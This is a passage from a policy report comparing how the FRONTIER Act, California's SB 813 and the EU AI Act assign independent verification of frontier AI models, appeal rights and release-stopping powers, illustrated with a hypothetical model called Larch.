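5. The company can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must set a schedule within 10 days. Either side can appeal the judgment to the D.C. Circuit within 30 days.

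The order stays in force unless the Secretary withdraws it or the court intervenes. The company can also ask the Secretary at any time to lift the order, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. Breaking the order can cost $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully breaks it faces up to 10 years in prison.

At the hearing, the official who issued the order reviews the evidence again. The court would defer to that official on the facts, and may suspend or overturn a final order only if the order is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or contrary to law. The court would not defer on legal questions such as the meaning of "imminent", because the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright* (2024) that judges must interpret statutes for themselves.

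Before a final order exists, courts can review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. If the Secretary halts Larch for 45 days and then lets the order lapse, the company may never get a judge to consider whether the halt was justified. The bill limits this problem by forbidding a second provisional order on the same facts. It also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, so officials could not avoid the hearing by pressuring the company privately.

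### Can anyone challenge a pass?

Only the developer can request a hearing or apply to lift an order. If the IVO finds Larch's safeguards adequate, a hospital association that disagrees cannot appeal the finding. An IVO is a private body, so its report is not an agency decision that a court could review. The association could ask the Secretary for an emergency order, but since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) courts have presumed that they cannot review an agency's refusal to take enforcement action.

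State attorneys general who join the scheme are in a slightly better position. They receive reports and can sue a developer that withholds access or publishes late, but the bill gives them no way to contest the IVO's judgment. Members of the public can confidentially report critical safety incidents to Commerce. The Under Secretary must review incident reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

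That leaves the IVO that approved the safeguards, or the office that licensed it, to correct a false pass. The Under Secretary can have a licensed IVO, possibly a different one, reproduce the findings at any time. The original IVO must also file a supplemental report within seven days of concluding that its earlier approval no longer holds. But the duty to publish covers only the regular reports, so the company could leave the favourable report on its website while Commerce held the retraction. The hospitals might not learn of the change until the next regular report, up to six months later.

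A simple remedy would be to let affected groups petition for a repeat assessment and require the Under Secretary to answer in writing. Petitioners would not need to see the confidential evidence, because a second IVO could examine it for them.

### Four answers to who can stop a release

Three rival proposals differ on this question. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint provides for a government evaluator that cannot block a model. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, from the same month, would let the government block or reverse a deployment. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models and has said that third-party audits alone are not enough, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* in the opinion newsletter amuse on X.

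Suppose an evaluation two weeks before Larch's planned release finds that its filters let through 4% of serious attempts. The evaluator judges the filters inadequate, but the company disagrees and wants to go ahead.

| Design | Who could stop the release | What happens to Larch |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce, for imminent catastrophic risk | It goes out on schedule unless the Secretary issues an order |
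| OpenAI's blueprint | The company; the government evaluator has no veto | It goes out if the company is willing to defy the evaluator |
| Anthropic's framework | The government | The government can hold it back, or withdraw it later |
| Gottheimer's review | A government agency, if the review includes a power to refuse | The company must submit to the review; the effect of failing depends on that power |

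Under the FRONTIER Act, the IVO's opinion on the company's proposed fixes might arrive a week after the release, and the public summary 16 days after it. The company would not have broken any rule by going ahead. OpenAI's design has a similar result, but the bad report comes from a public body that the company did not hire. That could make the report harder to dismiss, but the company would still choose how to respond.

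A power to reverse a deployment is useful because testers miss things, and the first good evidence that Larch is dangerous may come from its users. The power works when the model runs on the company's own servers. If the company has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, no order can retrieve the copies, so only a veto before release gives full protection.

amuse on X treats Gottheimer's proposal as a gate that a developer could fail to pass. But mandatory review and the power to refuse are separate things. A law could require Larch's maker to wait for an agency's report and then let it ignore the report, which would add delay without adding a gatekeeper. A bill along Gottheimer's lines would need to say which it meant, and what appeal a refused developer would have.

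The four designs differ most when a result is bad but not an emergency, as a 4% failure rate probably is. Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that developed and promotes the IVO model, supports the bill but wants the government to have more tools for closing gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. Commerce could, for instance, set a deadline for fixing the filters and restrict Larch to vetted customers until then. This would give the IVO's verdict some practical effect without making a private body the judge of every release.

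### Choosing your own verifier

The FRONTIER Act lets each developer retain its own IVO, which encourages verifier shopping, the search for the IVO most likely to approve. Suppose three licensed IVOs each have a 20% chance of passing an inadequate framework, and their errors are independent. A developer with an inadequate framework would pass 20% of the time if it were assigned an IVO, and about 49% of the time if it could consult all three and hire the most favourable. Real IVOs would make some of the same errors, which would lower the second figure, but the developer would still benefit from being able to choose.

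Defenders of the bill can point to its licensing rules, under which Commerce approves each IVO's methods, can have another IVO repeat its work and must revoke its licence if its approvals prove unsound. Fathom believes that competition between verifiers who are accountable for real outcomes will improve their methods faster than a fixed legal test would. This is plausible if developers want a respected verdict to reassure customers and insurers. If they mainly want a quick pass, verifiers will compete by being lenient, and licensing will do little to prevent this if Commerce seldom revokes a licence.

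Evidence from pollution auditing suggests that the way auditors are hired matters a great deal. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own auditors. In a two-year experiment, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some plants, paid them from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much random assignment achieved by itself. But Commerce could combine the same measures by assigning IVOs to developers and paying them from a levy.

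A more modest reform would require developers to disclose when they dismiss an IVO. A listed American company that changes its accountants must announce the change within four business days and disclose certain disagreements with the old firm. The bill places no similar requirement on a developer that replaces an IVO after a bad report. It also bars compliance auditors from charging fees that depend on their findings, but leaves the equivalent rules for IVOs to Commerce, although IVOs' verdicts require more judgment and leave more room for bias.

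### Capture, capacity and speed

Even an honest IVO might come to see things its clients' way. The top tier has only about five companies, so an IVO with two of them as clients could lose half its income if one left. The bill requires IVOs to disclose their funding and audit their own staff's independence, and the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report each year on threats to that independence. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made as events happen. The bill requires companies to keep assessment reports and supporting material for five years but not to log safety decisions as they make them, so an IVO that arrives months later may have to rely on what its client remembers.

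Moving the review into government would remove the fee but not the risk of capture. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions on Megaspeed, a data-centre company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. The department says it followed proper procedure. The Commerce Secretary would issue emergency orders and appoint the Under Secretary, so whatever the inquiry finds, an agency review would need some of the same protections as a private one, including published reasons and rules on financial interests.

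Both designs also need people who can do the work. amuse on X compares the bill to a city where only three firms may inspect bridges, every appointment takes nine months and an engineer whose design fails never learns why. The comparison fits a system of prior approval better than this bill, which lets a developer release a model while its assessment is under way. The duty to retain an IVO begins only a year after Commerce licenses the first one with capacity to take a client, so if there were no IVOs, the duty would be postponed and development could continue.

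A partial shortage would be more awkward. If Commerce licensed one IVO that could handle two clients, the other three companies could face penalties of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier when none was available. Subcontracting part of the work to a biosecurity group or a security firm would help. Gottheimer's agency would need the same scarce specialists, probably on government salaries. More staff would not solve the scientific problem either. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that building evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know remains very difficult.

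Critics could object that six months is a long time between reports if a developer's progress has doubled in speed, as METR estimated for Anthropic, because each interval then covers what used to be a year of improvement. Supplemental reports and extra assessments partly address this if someone notices the change. Critics could also object that a veto before release would let a slow reviewer keep a useful model from hospitals that need it. Congress could give the reviewer a deadline, but it would then have to say what happens if the deadline passes without a decision. Allowing the release would reward a company for handing over its records late, but preventing it would let an understaffed agency block a model by failing to finish its review.

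### Who pays for the gate

amuse on X also argues that a new laboratory must be able to understand its obligations, budget for them and meet them before its money runs out. Established companies can afford large compliance departments, and the newsletter cites a *Washington Examiner* report that OpenAI's lobbyists support regulatory provisions in the bill. As the newsletter itself accepts, the tiers answer much of this objection. A small company would not need an IVO, and one that did would have spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years. Even if continuing assessment cost $10 million a year, a generous figure by Brundage and colleagues' estimates, that would be about 0.3% of its average yearly spending.

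Entering the market may be harder for verifiers than for developers. Before it can sign its first client, a new IVO must recruit scarce experts, prove its independence from the industry that employs most of them, and get a licence. If only two or three succeed, there will be little of the competition that Fathom expects.

Protecting small developers also reduces safety. A company with $4 billion in revenue and $9 billion in AI spending could train a model as dangerous as any in the top tier, and its only regular outside check would be an audit against rules it had written. The Secretary could still halt the model in an emergency, but there would be no IVO to warn of the danger.

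## California's law on independent verification organizations

While Congress debates the FRONTIER Act, California already has a law on IVOs. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. Under the law, a state agency decides which verifiers are qualified, but developers do not have to hire one, and the law does not define an acceptable level of risk. Earlier versions of the bill would have let private certifiers, and later a public commission, write the standards for AI systems.

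### Four versions of one bill

SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patients' records, but a month later its author, Democratic senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the whole text. The new version, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), created "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" (MROs), private bodies that would certify AI models and applications. The state's Attorney General would designate them for three years at a time. Each applicant would submit a plan for auditing systems and reducing their risks. The Attorney General could accept or reject the plan but not change it, so an MRO would both write the standard and judge who met it.

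The bill stalled in the Senate Appropriations Committee in May 2025 and came back in revised form in January 2026. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which collects the bill's texts and official analyses, shows that an eight-member state commission would have replaced the Attorney General in designating verifiers, now called IVOs. Commissioners could not work for AI companies or hold shares in them directly. But each IVO would still propose its own definition of acceptable risk, with measures and target levels, and the commission could not edit the plan. If the commission approved one applicant that proposed to pass Larch at a failure rate of 2% and another that proposed 5%, Larch's maker could choose its own risk threshold by choosing its verifier.

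In June 2026, the Assembly's version had the commission itself write the standards. The commission now had seven seats: two for businesses that develop or use AI, and one each for an academic safety researcher, civil society, workers, the accounting profession and the Attorney General. It would write minimum standards for complying with state law and advanced standards for systems that went well beyond it. IVOs would apply the advanced standards. Of all the versions, this one came closest to having a representative body set the standards and specialists judge who met them.

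The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, infrastructure and every other field that uses AI. Analysts for the Assembly Appropriations Committee expected the ongoing costs to reach tens of millions of dollars. On August 24, McNerney removed the commission. The Assembly passed the final text on August 30 by 67 votes to 6, and the Senate agreed to it the same day without opposition. The official history records 37 Senate votes in favour, although the roll-call list in LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) has 39.

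| | 2025 | January 2026 | June to mid-August 2026 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard | Each MRO, in a plan the Attorney General approves | Each IVO, in a plan the commission approves | The commission | Each IVO proposes its methods; the agency sets criteria for IVOs |
| Who judges a system | The MRO | The IVO | AI auditors; IVOs for the advanced standards | An IVO or other auditor, if a company hires one |
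| What a favourable verdict is worth in court | A defence to most claims (March); a presumption of reasonable care (May) | Nothing specified | From July, evidence that does not settle the case | Evidence that does not settle the case |
| Who can remove a verifier | The Attorney General | The commission | The state, under procedures the commission writes | The agency, under procedures it writes |

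### Should certification protect a company from lawsuits?

Suppose an MRO has certified Larch, and criminals then use Larch to shut down a hospital's network. The hospital sues Larch's developer for negligence. Under the March 2025 text, the certificate would have been a complete defence unless the developer had caused the harm intentionally. It would also have protected anyone who deployed or used Larch.

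Supporters thought this protection would make a voluntary scheme work by rewarding companies that took part. According to the bill's findings, a lower risk of litigation would encourage investment, and companies would take more care to qualify for it. A group of academics and civil society experts wrote that AI was changing too quickly for traditional agencies, and that independent experts could set strong standards while remaining accountable to government. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, had a more direct interest, since it hoped to become an MRO and believed that only a few organisations could qualify.

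The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis took the opposite view, arguing that a certified company would have little financial reason to look for new dangers. A business using the certified system would have a reason not to look, because it would be harder to prove that the business intended harm if it didn't know about the dangers. The analysis described a firm that notices serious faults in a certified self-driving system, puts the cars on the road anyway and kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not sue the firm or the developer. Competition among MROs for clients might also lower standards.

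The Consumer Attorneys of California added that companies didn't need the legal protection because courts could already consider whether a defendant had followed a good industry standard. The group argued that victims should not lose their rights because a certifier had set a bad standard. A coalition of public interest groups pointed out that a company would keep its protection even after its MRO had begun to withdraw the certificate.

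The dispute is largely about how well lawsuits work. Suppose better filters costing $10 million would cut Larch's failure rate from 4% to 2% and spare hospitals $30 million in losses. If the hospitals could recover all their losses in court, Larch would save money by buying the filters. A shield would remove that motive if the certifier accepted 4%. But victims of a break-in may struggle to prove which model helped the attackers. If the hospitals could recover only a quarter of their losses, the filters would save Larch just $7.5 million in damages, and it would not buy them. A certifier that required 2% would then improve safety more than the courts would. The shield therefore makes most sense where lawsuits are weak and certifiers are strict, and the 2025 bill did little to keep certifiers strict.

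The Judiciary Committee approved the bill 10 to 0 in April 2025, after McNerney agreed to weaken the bill's liability shield. A certificate would now create only a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which contrary evidence could overcome. Businesses that deployed the system lost all protection. The presumption might have given developers little extra protection, because someone who sues for negligence already has to produce evidence of carelessness.

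The liability shield was gone by January 2026. Under the enacted law, an audit that follows a standard "identified" under it is relevant to a lawsuit over harm but not conclusive. This is close to what the Consumer Attorneys said courts could do anyway. The clause does not require the auditor to be an IVO or the result to be favourable, so Larch's maker could use a good audit in its defence, and the hospital could try to use a bad one against the company.

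The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that the law never defines an identified standard. It also feared that companies would in practice be expected to get the voluntary audits, because a jury might ask why a careful company had not had one. People who want more audits may welcome that pressure. Without it, a developer has little to gain from hiring an IVO beyond the trust of its customers and insurers.

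### What the agency must do by January 1, 2028

The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces in full, puts the Government Operations Agency, which includes the state's technology department, in charge of IVO designation rules. By January 1, 2028, the agency must write the application requirements for IVOs, the criteria for choosing them, and the procedures for suspending or ending a designation. It must then keep the requirements and criteria up to date.

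Applicants must describe their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. At a minimum, the agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, employs enough experts, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. The draft of August 24 barred IVOs from depending financially on those companies. Two days later, the final text dropped that ban and let an IVO charge a client market rates, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. An IVO paid this way may still hope that the client will hire it again.

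The deadline applies to the rules, not to the first designation. The law does not explicitly require the agency to designate anyone, whereas both earlier designation schemes required at least one verifier. An IVO's first annual report is due no sooner than 12 months after its designation. If the agency designated its first IVO on the day of the deadline, that IVO's first report to legislators would not be due until 2029.

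The agency will also have to resolve an apparent conflict in the law's definitions. An IVO must be an "AI auditor", defined as someone who conducts covered audits, which check the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Yet the law also lets an IVO register without auditing legal compliance. In its letter supporting the bill, Anthropic sharply distinguished auditors, who check internal controls, from IVOs, which it said have the expertise to assess the models themselves. On a strict reading of the definition, an organisation that only tests dangerous capabilities might not qualify as an IVO, although it is the kind of verifier Anthropic had in mind.

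The annual reports will cover an IVO's methods, changes to its application, and changes in its governance or funding that affect its independence. They need not include results, so legislators could read how an IVO tests filters without learning that Larch had failed. Under the January version, IVOs would have reported the combined results of their assessments, the fixes they had prescribed and whether companies had made them.

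The law creates verifiers without requiring audits, but it may still matter because a shortage of recognised auditors had become a standard argument against requiring audits. Before passing SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, legislators had removed its audit requirement, and other audit proposals had also failed. In a letter about a related bill, the Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the supply of AI auditors virtually non-existent and asked for rules on auditors' credentials, independence and accountability. If California designates several good IVOs, opponents of a future audit requirement will no longer be able to cite a shortage of auditors.

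According to an analysis carried by CalMatters, Illinois's SB 315 applies to developers of large foundation models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each year they must hire a third party to check whether they have substantially complied with the law, including its requirement to write and follow a safety framework. The auditor gets access to all the material it reasonably needs and reports on significant departures from the law and on internal controls. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency can see the full report, while the public gets a high-level summary. The legislature passed the bill in May 2026, and a California analysis from August describes it as enacted. Illinois therefore requires audits and tells auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, while California will recognize verifiers that no company has to hire. Neither law makes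 Larch's release conditional on an outside verdict on its safeguards.

### Removing a verifier

The agency's procedures must take account of six kinds of misconduct or failure: not following appropriate standards, misleading statements in applications or reports, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses, and any other conduct that casts doubt on an IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence.

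The list does not include approving a system that goes on to hurt people. The 2025 bill let the Attorney General revoke a designation if a certified system caused significant harm, and the January 2026 version contained a similar rule. Under such a rule, a careful IVO could lose its designation through bad luck. If an IVO correctly finds that Larch has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and the state considers 1% acceptable, a disaster does not prove that the IVO made a mistake. But without the rule, a lenient IVO has less to fear from passing an unsafe system, because after a disaster the agency would have to show that the IVO had broken a standard or done incompetent work.

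The law also leaves most of the procedure to the agency. It does not specify who can start a case, whether an IVO is entitled to a hearing, whether it can keep working while the case is pending or how it can appeal. An IVO could still go to court. Since *Bixby v. Pierno* (1971), California judges have weighed the evidence afresh when an agency takes away a fundamental right that someone already holds, such as a licence to practise a profession. They usually defer to an agency that refuses to grant a licence. An IVO designation is harder to classify, because people can test AI systems for a living without one.

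### What developers and the public can challenge

A developer has no right to appeal an IVO's verdict, but it has little need to. If an IVO finds Larch's filters inadequate, Larch can still release the model. It can also keep the report private and hire a different verifier, unless its contract with the IVO forbids this.

The hospitals are in a weaker position because they have no right to see the report, ask for a second assessment or have the agency investigate the IVO. They could send the agency evidence that an IVO had been careless, but the law does not require the agency to reply.

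The public's part in writing the criteria is also uncertain. The agency must set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and must report the groups' findings to the Legislature. Consumer, labour and civil society groups are among those the agency must consult "as appropriate", so it could leave any of them out. In the abandoned commission, civil society and workers would each have had a seat and a vote.

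California's ordinary rule-making law may fill part of this gap. It generally requires agencies to publish proposed rules and accept comments before adopting them. The Chamber of Commerce had asked for clarity on whether this procedure would apply to the commission's standards. SB 813 neither mentions the procedure nor exempts the agency from it. If the procedure applies, a hospital association could comment on the criteria for IVOs and challenge those criteria in court. The association could not contest a 2% limit for Larch this way, because SB 813 does not direct the agency to set one.

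### A standing board for audit standards

Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, argue for a permanent board that writes audit standards and keeps revising both the standards and the methods of auditing. They consider it harmful simply to publish more standards, because these will soon be inconsistent and out of date.

They give four reasons why a fixed standard fails. Developers keep changing their systems; within a year, ChatGPT gained a new underlying model and the ability to read and make images. Larger models can develop abilities that nobody predicted. People find new ways to use a model, as when programs such as AutoGPT turned a text generator into an agent that could carry out multi-step plans. Other technology also changes, so a model that poses no biological risk today could become dangerous as tools for designing organisms improve.

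Larch's maker, for example, plans to let the model execute code. A standard that tests only whether the model will explain how to break into a network would then miss the danger that it breaks in itself. A board could add a test for this within weeks, whereas a legislature might need a year.

Manheim and colleagues also want auditors to examine how a company builds its systems and whether its staff take safety seriously, since testing a finished product cannot reveal every problem with its training. They want the people a system harms and those it benefits to have a say in what auditors examine. This matters partly because, as the Center for Democracy and Technology points out, there is little agreement on which AI risks are most important.

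A board would also keep verifiers from writing tests that their clients are sure to pass. But auditors who all use the same tests will miss the same dangers. Rival boards would bring back the inconsistency that Manheim and colleagues want to end. TechNet, a technology trade group, made a similar complaint about SB 813, noting that Ohio was considering its own IVO scheme and Connecticut a pilot programme. A national or international board would avoid this inconsistency, but companies would have more reason to try to capture it, a danger that Manheim and colleagues see in the regulation of medicines.

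Accounting offers a model for who should sit on such a board. After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to set standards for auditors and inspect their work. Congress reserved exactly two of the five seats for accountants and made the board's standards subject to approval by the Securities and Exchange Commission, a public agency. With a similar arrangement for AI, specialists could work out how to measure the failure rate of Larch's filters, and the 2% limit would need a public body's approval.

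## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires some companies to get an outside body's approval before they can sell a product, whereas California will designate verifiers that no company has to hire. The Act also lets a public authority order a dangerous model off the market. It covers anyone who sells AI systems or general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they have their headquarters, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended text. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore have to comply.

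The Act sets separate rules for high-risk AI systems and general-purpose AI models. High-risk systems are products for sensitive uses such as hiring, face recognition and medical diagnosis. Before such a product goes on sale, the company must show that it meets the legal requirements. Sometimes the company can do this itself. Otherwise it needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that an EU member state has designated to assess whether products meet EU law. No notified body certifies general-purpose models such as Larch. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission (the EU's executive), supervises the developers of these models, with advice from a panel of scientists.

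### When a company may assess itself

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. The new dates are fixed, so further delays to the standards would not move them.

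| Type of system | Who assesses it | From |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems whose maker has fully applied harmonised standards | The company or a notified body, as the company prefers | December 2, 2027 |
| Other biometric systems | A notified body | December 2, 2027 |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring, credit, education and border control | The company | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, lifts and toys | The company or a notified body, depending on the law for that product | August 2, 2028 |

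Biometric systems here means systems that identify people at a distance, sort them into categories or infer their emotions. Harmonised standards are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a company follows them in full, the law presumes that its product complies. If the standards for biometric systems are still missing in December 2027, and the Commission has not issued its own specifications, every maker of such a system will need a notified body to assess it.

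For most other sensitive uses, no outsider has to examine the product before it goes on sale. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants checks its own documents and quality controls against the Act, then signs a declaration that the software complies. The Commission may require assessment by a notified body for these uses too, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object.

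AI in a regulated product is assessed under the rules for that product. For example, a notified body already examines most medical software and will check the AI requirements at the same time. The 2026 amendment lets existing bodies do this for now if they have shown that they meet certain independence and competence requirements, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by January 28, 2028. If the product's own law lets manufacturers assess their own products, they can still do so when they add AI, provided they follow standards covering all the AI requirements.

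A public regulator does the notified body's job when police or immigration authorities are to use a biometric system that needs outside assessment. The amendment also makes the AI Office responsible for assessing certain systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same company. The Commission must entrust that work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf. The company still pays the notified body directly but no longer chooses it, which removes one of the incentives for leniency that Duflo and colleagues addressed in Gujarat.

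### Appealing against a refused certificate

Suppose a company wants to sell cameras that recognise banned supporters at football stadiums. No harmonised standard is ready, so the company applies to a notified body. Tests show that the cameras wrongly flag 0.3% of innocent spectators, or about 120 people in a crowd of 40,000. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but gives no number. The notified body therefore has to decide whether 120 is too many, which means it makes the adequacy judgment and, in effect, also sets the risk threshold.

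The notified body can examine the training data, ask for more tests, and run its own if the company's are unconvincing. It can also examine the trained model if other methods have proved insufficient. If it refuses the certificate, it must give detailed reasons, and the company cannot lawfully sell the cameras. This makes the notified body a gatekeeper, unlike METR at Anthropic or an IVO in California.

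The company can improve the cameras and apply again. It can also apply to another notified body, but not to both at once, because each applicant must declare that it has not lodged the same application elsewhere. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 45*, a body that refuses a certificate must inform the national authority that oversees it and the other notified bodies. The second body will therefore know about the first refusal, which makes shopping for a lenient verifier harder than under the FRONTIER Act.

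A company can appeal against a notified body's decision. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 44* page, an appeal procedure "shall be available", but the text does not specify who must provide it. By contrast, Article 48 of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, reproduced in Springflod's *Article 48 Appeal against decisions of notified bodies*, gives that duty to member states. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act would have done the same and opened the procedure to anyone with a legitimate interest in the decision, but legislators dropped both provisions.

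The Act leaves nearly everything else about the appeal to national law and the notified bodies' own rules, including the deadline, the standard of review and whether a suspended certificate stays in force during the appeal. The first appeal will probably go to the notified body itself, because the international standard for product certifiers, ISO/IEC 17065, requires them to assign appeals to staff who did not work on the original decision. After that, the company might sue for breach of contract in a civil court, or go to an administrative court in a country that treats certification as a public function.

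These differences could decide the case. A reviewer who considers the matter afresh might find 120 false alarms tolerable for a system that keeps violent people out, while a deferential one would probably uphold the refusal, so two companies with identical cameras could get different results in different countries. If the Commission had entrusted the assessment to the notified body, the company might be able to go to the EU's own courts, but the amendment does not settle this.

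A supporters' association that objects to a favourable decision is in a weaker position. Article 44 covers appeals against issued certificates, which suggests that someone other than the company might appeal, but it gives outsiders no explicit right to do so. The association's surer route is to complain to the national market surveillance authority, which regulates products on sale. The authority can investigate the cameras and order them off the market even though they have a certificate.

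Nobody has tested any of this. The appeal rule already applies, but no company needs a certificate for an AI system until December 2027.

### The breast implants that TÜV Rheinland certified

People hurt by a product that a notified body wrongly approved usually have to sue, and the Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) scandal shows how difficult this can be. PIP, a French company, sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women around the world. Many of the implants contained cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, and PIP went bankrupt. Many of the women then sought compensation from TÜV Rheinland, the German notified body that had certified PIP's quality system.

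TÜV visited PIP's premises eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never examined the implants or PIP's business records, which could have shown how little approved gel the company was buying. TÜV argued that PIP had deceived it too, and that the law had not required it to do more.

In Germany, Elisabeth Schmitt sued the notified body TÜV Rheinland for €40,000 and lost in two courts. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU's Court of Justice what the rules on medical devices required. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU court held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, inspect devices or read business records, but had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not comply. National law would determine whether patients could recover damages. The German court found that TÜV had received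 no warning of possible non-compliance, and Schmitt lost. In a separate case in 2020, the German court accepted that a notified body could in principle owe patients damages.

A French court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, but an appeal court reversed that ruling in 2015. France's highest civil court overturned the reversal in 2018. In 2021, 11 years after the fraud came to light, the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV had been negligent.

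The 2017 ruling interpreted an older law on medical devices, but a similar problem could arise with AI certifiers. A duty that begins only when warning signs appear gives a certifier little reason to look for them. The EU has since required unannounced audits for makers of higher-risk medical devices. The AI Act requires periodic audits but does not require them to be unannounced.

The Act requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance, unless the state accepts liability for them, so a claimant who wins should be paid. But the EU has no common rules on when a certifier must compensate people harmed by an AI system, and the Commission withdrew its proposal for a directive on AI liability in 2025. A spectator wrongly turned away because of the cameras may have lost only the price of a ticket, which is too little to justify a decade of litigation.

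Suspending or removing a careless certifier may protect the public better than lawsuits do. National authorities can do this, and under Article 37 the Commission can step in when a member state fails to correct a certifier that no longer meets the requirements.

### From a scientific alert to a fine

Larch would fall under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, because its maker trained it with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The AI Act presumes systemic risk above that threshold, which is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

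The scientific panel is the specialist body in this system. It has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page, and its tasks include advising on how to classify and evaluate models. Suppose Larch is on sale in the EU and the panel suspects criminals are using it to break into hospital networks in several countries.

1. The panel sends the AI Office a qualified alert, a written warning that sets out the facts and the panel's reasons. The European Commission's *Article 90* page explains that the panel can do this when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk.
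2. The Commission informs the AI Board, which represents the member states, and decides whether to act. The European Commission's *Recital 163* describes alerts as triggering follow-ups such as investigations. But recitals only explain a law, and Article 90 itself says that the Commission "may" act.
3. The AI Office requests documents and information from Larch's maker. It can hold talks with the company before asking for access to the model.
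4. After consulting the Board, the AI Office may evaluate Larch itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this when the company's information is insufficient or when the Office is investigating a systemic risk, particularly after an alert. Independent experts, including panel members, can do the testing, and the Commission can request access to the source code.
5. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission may ask the company to reduce the risk. It may also ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall Larch. The Act uses the word "request", but a company that refuses can be fined.
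6. The Commission sends the company its preliminary findings and hears its reply before imposing a fine. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in sales could owe €600 million.

Larch's maker can then challenge the decision before the EU's General Court, normally within about two months, and appeal from there to the Court of Justice on points of law. The judges have unlimited jurisdiction over the fine, so they can reassess it and cancel, reduce or increase it. They defer more to the Commission's technical judgment. In complex scientific matters, they look mainly for manifest errors, although since *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005) they have also checked whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and complete. An order to withdraw Larch stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

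The panel cannot compel anyone to act in this process. It can ask the Commission to request records from Larch's maker, and it can send a reasoned warning to the officials who have the power to order an evaluation, a recall or a fine. Those officials would find it awkward to explain after a disaster why they had ignored a warning. In the terms used for other audits, the panel is an adviser and the Commission is the gatekeeper, though it can usually intervene only once a model is on the market.

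The 2026 amendment gave the AI Office more powers over AI systems than over the models inside them. For a system under its supervision, such as a chatbot that Larch's maker has built on Larch, the Office can enter business premises in the EU, question staff and seal records. Its powers over the model itself, under Articles 91 to 93, do not include entering premises. If the evidence about Larch's training is on a server that the company has not mentioned, the Office has to rely on asking the right questions to find it.

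### Member states and stakeholders

The AI Board has one representative from each member state. It advises the Commission, helps national authorities apply the Act consistently and collects governments' views on qualified alerts. The Commission must consult the Board before it evaluates a model, but the Board has no veto. A government that considers Larch too dangerous for its hospitals can use the Board to press the Commission to act, but cannot force it to.

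The advisory forum's members have a stake in the rules. They come from industry, small businesses, universities and civil society, and the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity have permanent seats, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. The forum gives opinions when the Board or the Commission asks for them, but it cannot issue a qualified alert. A hospital association with a seat could argue for stricter rules, but if it learned of an attack involving Larch, it would have to persuade the scientists or the AI Office to take up the case.

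A company that builds its own product on Larch has a better route. Companies that build on a model have a legal right to complain to the AI Office that the model's developer has broken the Act, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A hospital that only suffers an attack does not have this right. It can use the complaint tool that the authorities have introduced, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, but the Commission would still choose whether to investigate.

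### How far the Commission has gone

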